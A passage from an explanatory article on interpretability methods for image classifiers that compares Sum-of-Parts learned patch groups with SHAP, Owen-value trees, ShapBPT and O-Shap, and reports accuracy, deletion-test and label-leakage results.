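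A later version of the paper, presented at ICML 2025, treats the exponential growth as a conjecture and extends the positive result. For a polynomial that combines *m* different sets of inputs, *m* overlapping groups are enough to make the error zero. Finding these groups is close to listing the Harsanyi dividends, the interaction terms that explained the gap between summed and group scores. The list is short for Rule 3, but a complicated network could need an impractical number of groups.

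### Learning the groups

A Sum-of-Parts model makes a prediction in three steps. A group generator looks at the whole image and selects several sets of patches. The original network then classifies each set separately, with the other patches blacked out. Finally, a selector gives each group a weight *cᵢ*, often zero, and the model adds up the weighted outputs:

$$y=\sum_i c_i\,y_i$$

The terms of this sum are the explanation. They match the prediction exactly because the model computes the prediction from them.

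In the 2023 version, a patch could partly belong to a group. The 2025 version selects exactly 20% of the patches for each group, because a patch with a small nonzero weight could still pass information to the network. It keeps the original network fixed and trains only the generator and the selector, using up to 20 groups. Five groups worked about as well as 20, but using two instead of five raised the error rate by 6 percentage points.

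Both versions were less accurate than the original network. The 2023 version classified 88.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 91.6% for the original, and the 2025 version had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 9.7%. The 2025 version still had the lowest error among the 15 models of this type in the comparison. For most of these models, You and colleagues gave the network only the patches that another attribution method ranked highest.

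As with the image trees, the results depend on the test. The 2023 paper reports two deletion tests on ImageNet, where a lower score is better. When pixels were deleted one at a time, Sum-of-Parts scored 0.393, behind SHAP at 0.301 and integrated gradients at 0.236. When whole groups were deleted, it came first with 0.284, against 0.301 for SHAP and 0.561 for integrated gradients. The 2025 paper uses two tests that grow or shrink all the groups together, and Sum-of-Parts came first in both on ImageNet. Tests on groups suit a model that works with groups, but they don't show that it explains single pixels well.

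The generator in a model like this sees the whole image, so it could also recognise the object and leak the label through the shapes of the groups. You et al. checked this by training a second network to predict the label from the group shapes alone. It was right 0.1% of the time, no better than chance with 1,000 classes, so the learned groups are unlikely to reveal the label by their shape. For groups made from two of the other attribution methods, accuracy on the same test was 13.4% and 10.7%.

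### Fixed, data-derived and learned groups

| | Fixed groups | Groups derived from the image | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | SHAP's rectangles, header fields | ShapBPT, O-Shap | Sum-of-Parts |
| Model explained | The original | The original | A new model built around the original |
| Scores add up to | The original model's change in output | The original model's change in output | The new model's output |
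| Same groups for every input | Yes | No | No |

Learned groups have the strongest guarantee of fidelity, but only for the new model. If a hospital uses the original network, a doctor can't learn from a Sum-of-Parts explanation how that network reached its diagnosis. Even for the new model, the explanation shows how much a group of patches contributed, but not how the model combined the patches within the group.

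Owen values explain the original network, and the scores add up to the same total for any tree. That is a weak check, because different trees can divide the total very differently. The insertion and deletion results give some support for ShapBPT's colour regions over rectangles. The published figures for O-Shap mainly show that its segments match objects.

Groups that follow an object's outline are easier to read in a single image. A model can learn such groups without being trained on outlines. In the 2025 paper, the learned groups had an IoU of 0.63 with the labelled object, compared with 0.51 for the next-best method. But learned groups, like colour regions, change from image to image, so there is no obvious way to average a group's score over a dataset. You et al. addressed this in a study of simulated maps of matter in the universe by sorting the learned groups into known types of structure.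 When the model estimated the average density of matter, large empty regions had an average weight of 51% and dense clusters 34%.

Header fields keep the same name and meaning in every packet, so an auditor can compare their scores across a dataset. The auditor still has to choose how to nest the fields, and can check how much that choice affects the scores by scoring the same packets under a second reasonable tree.
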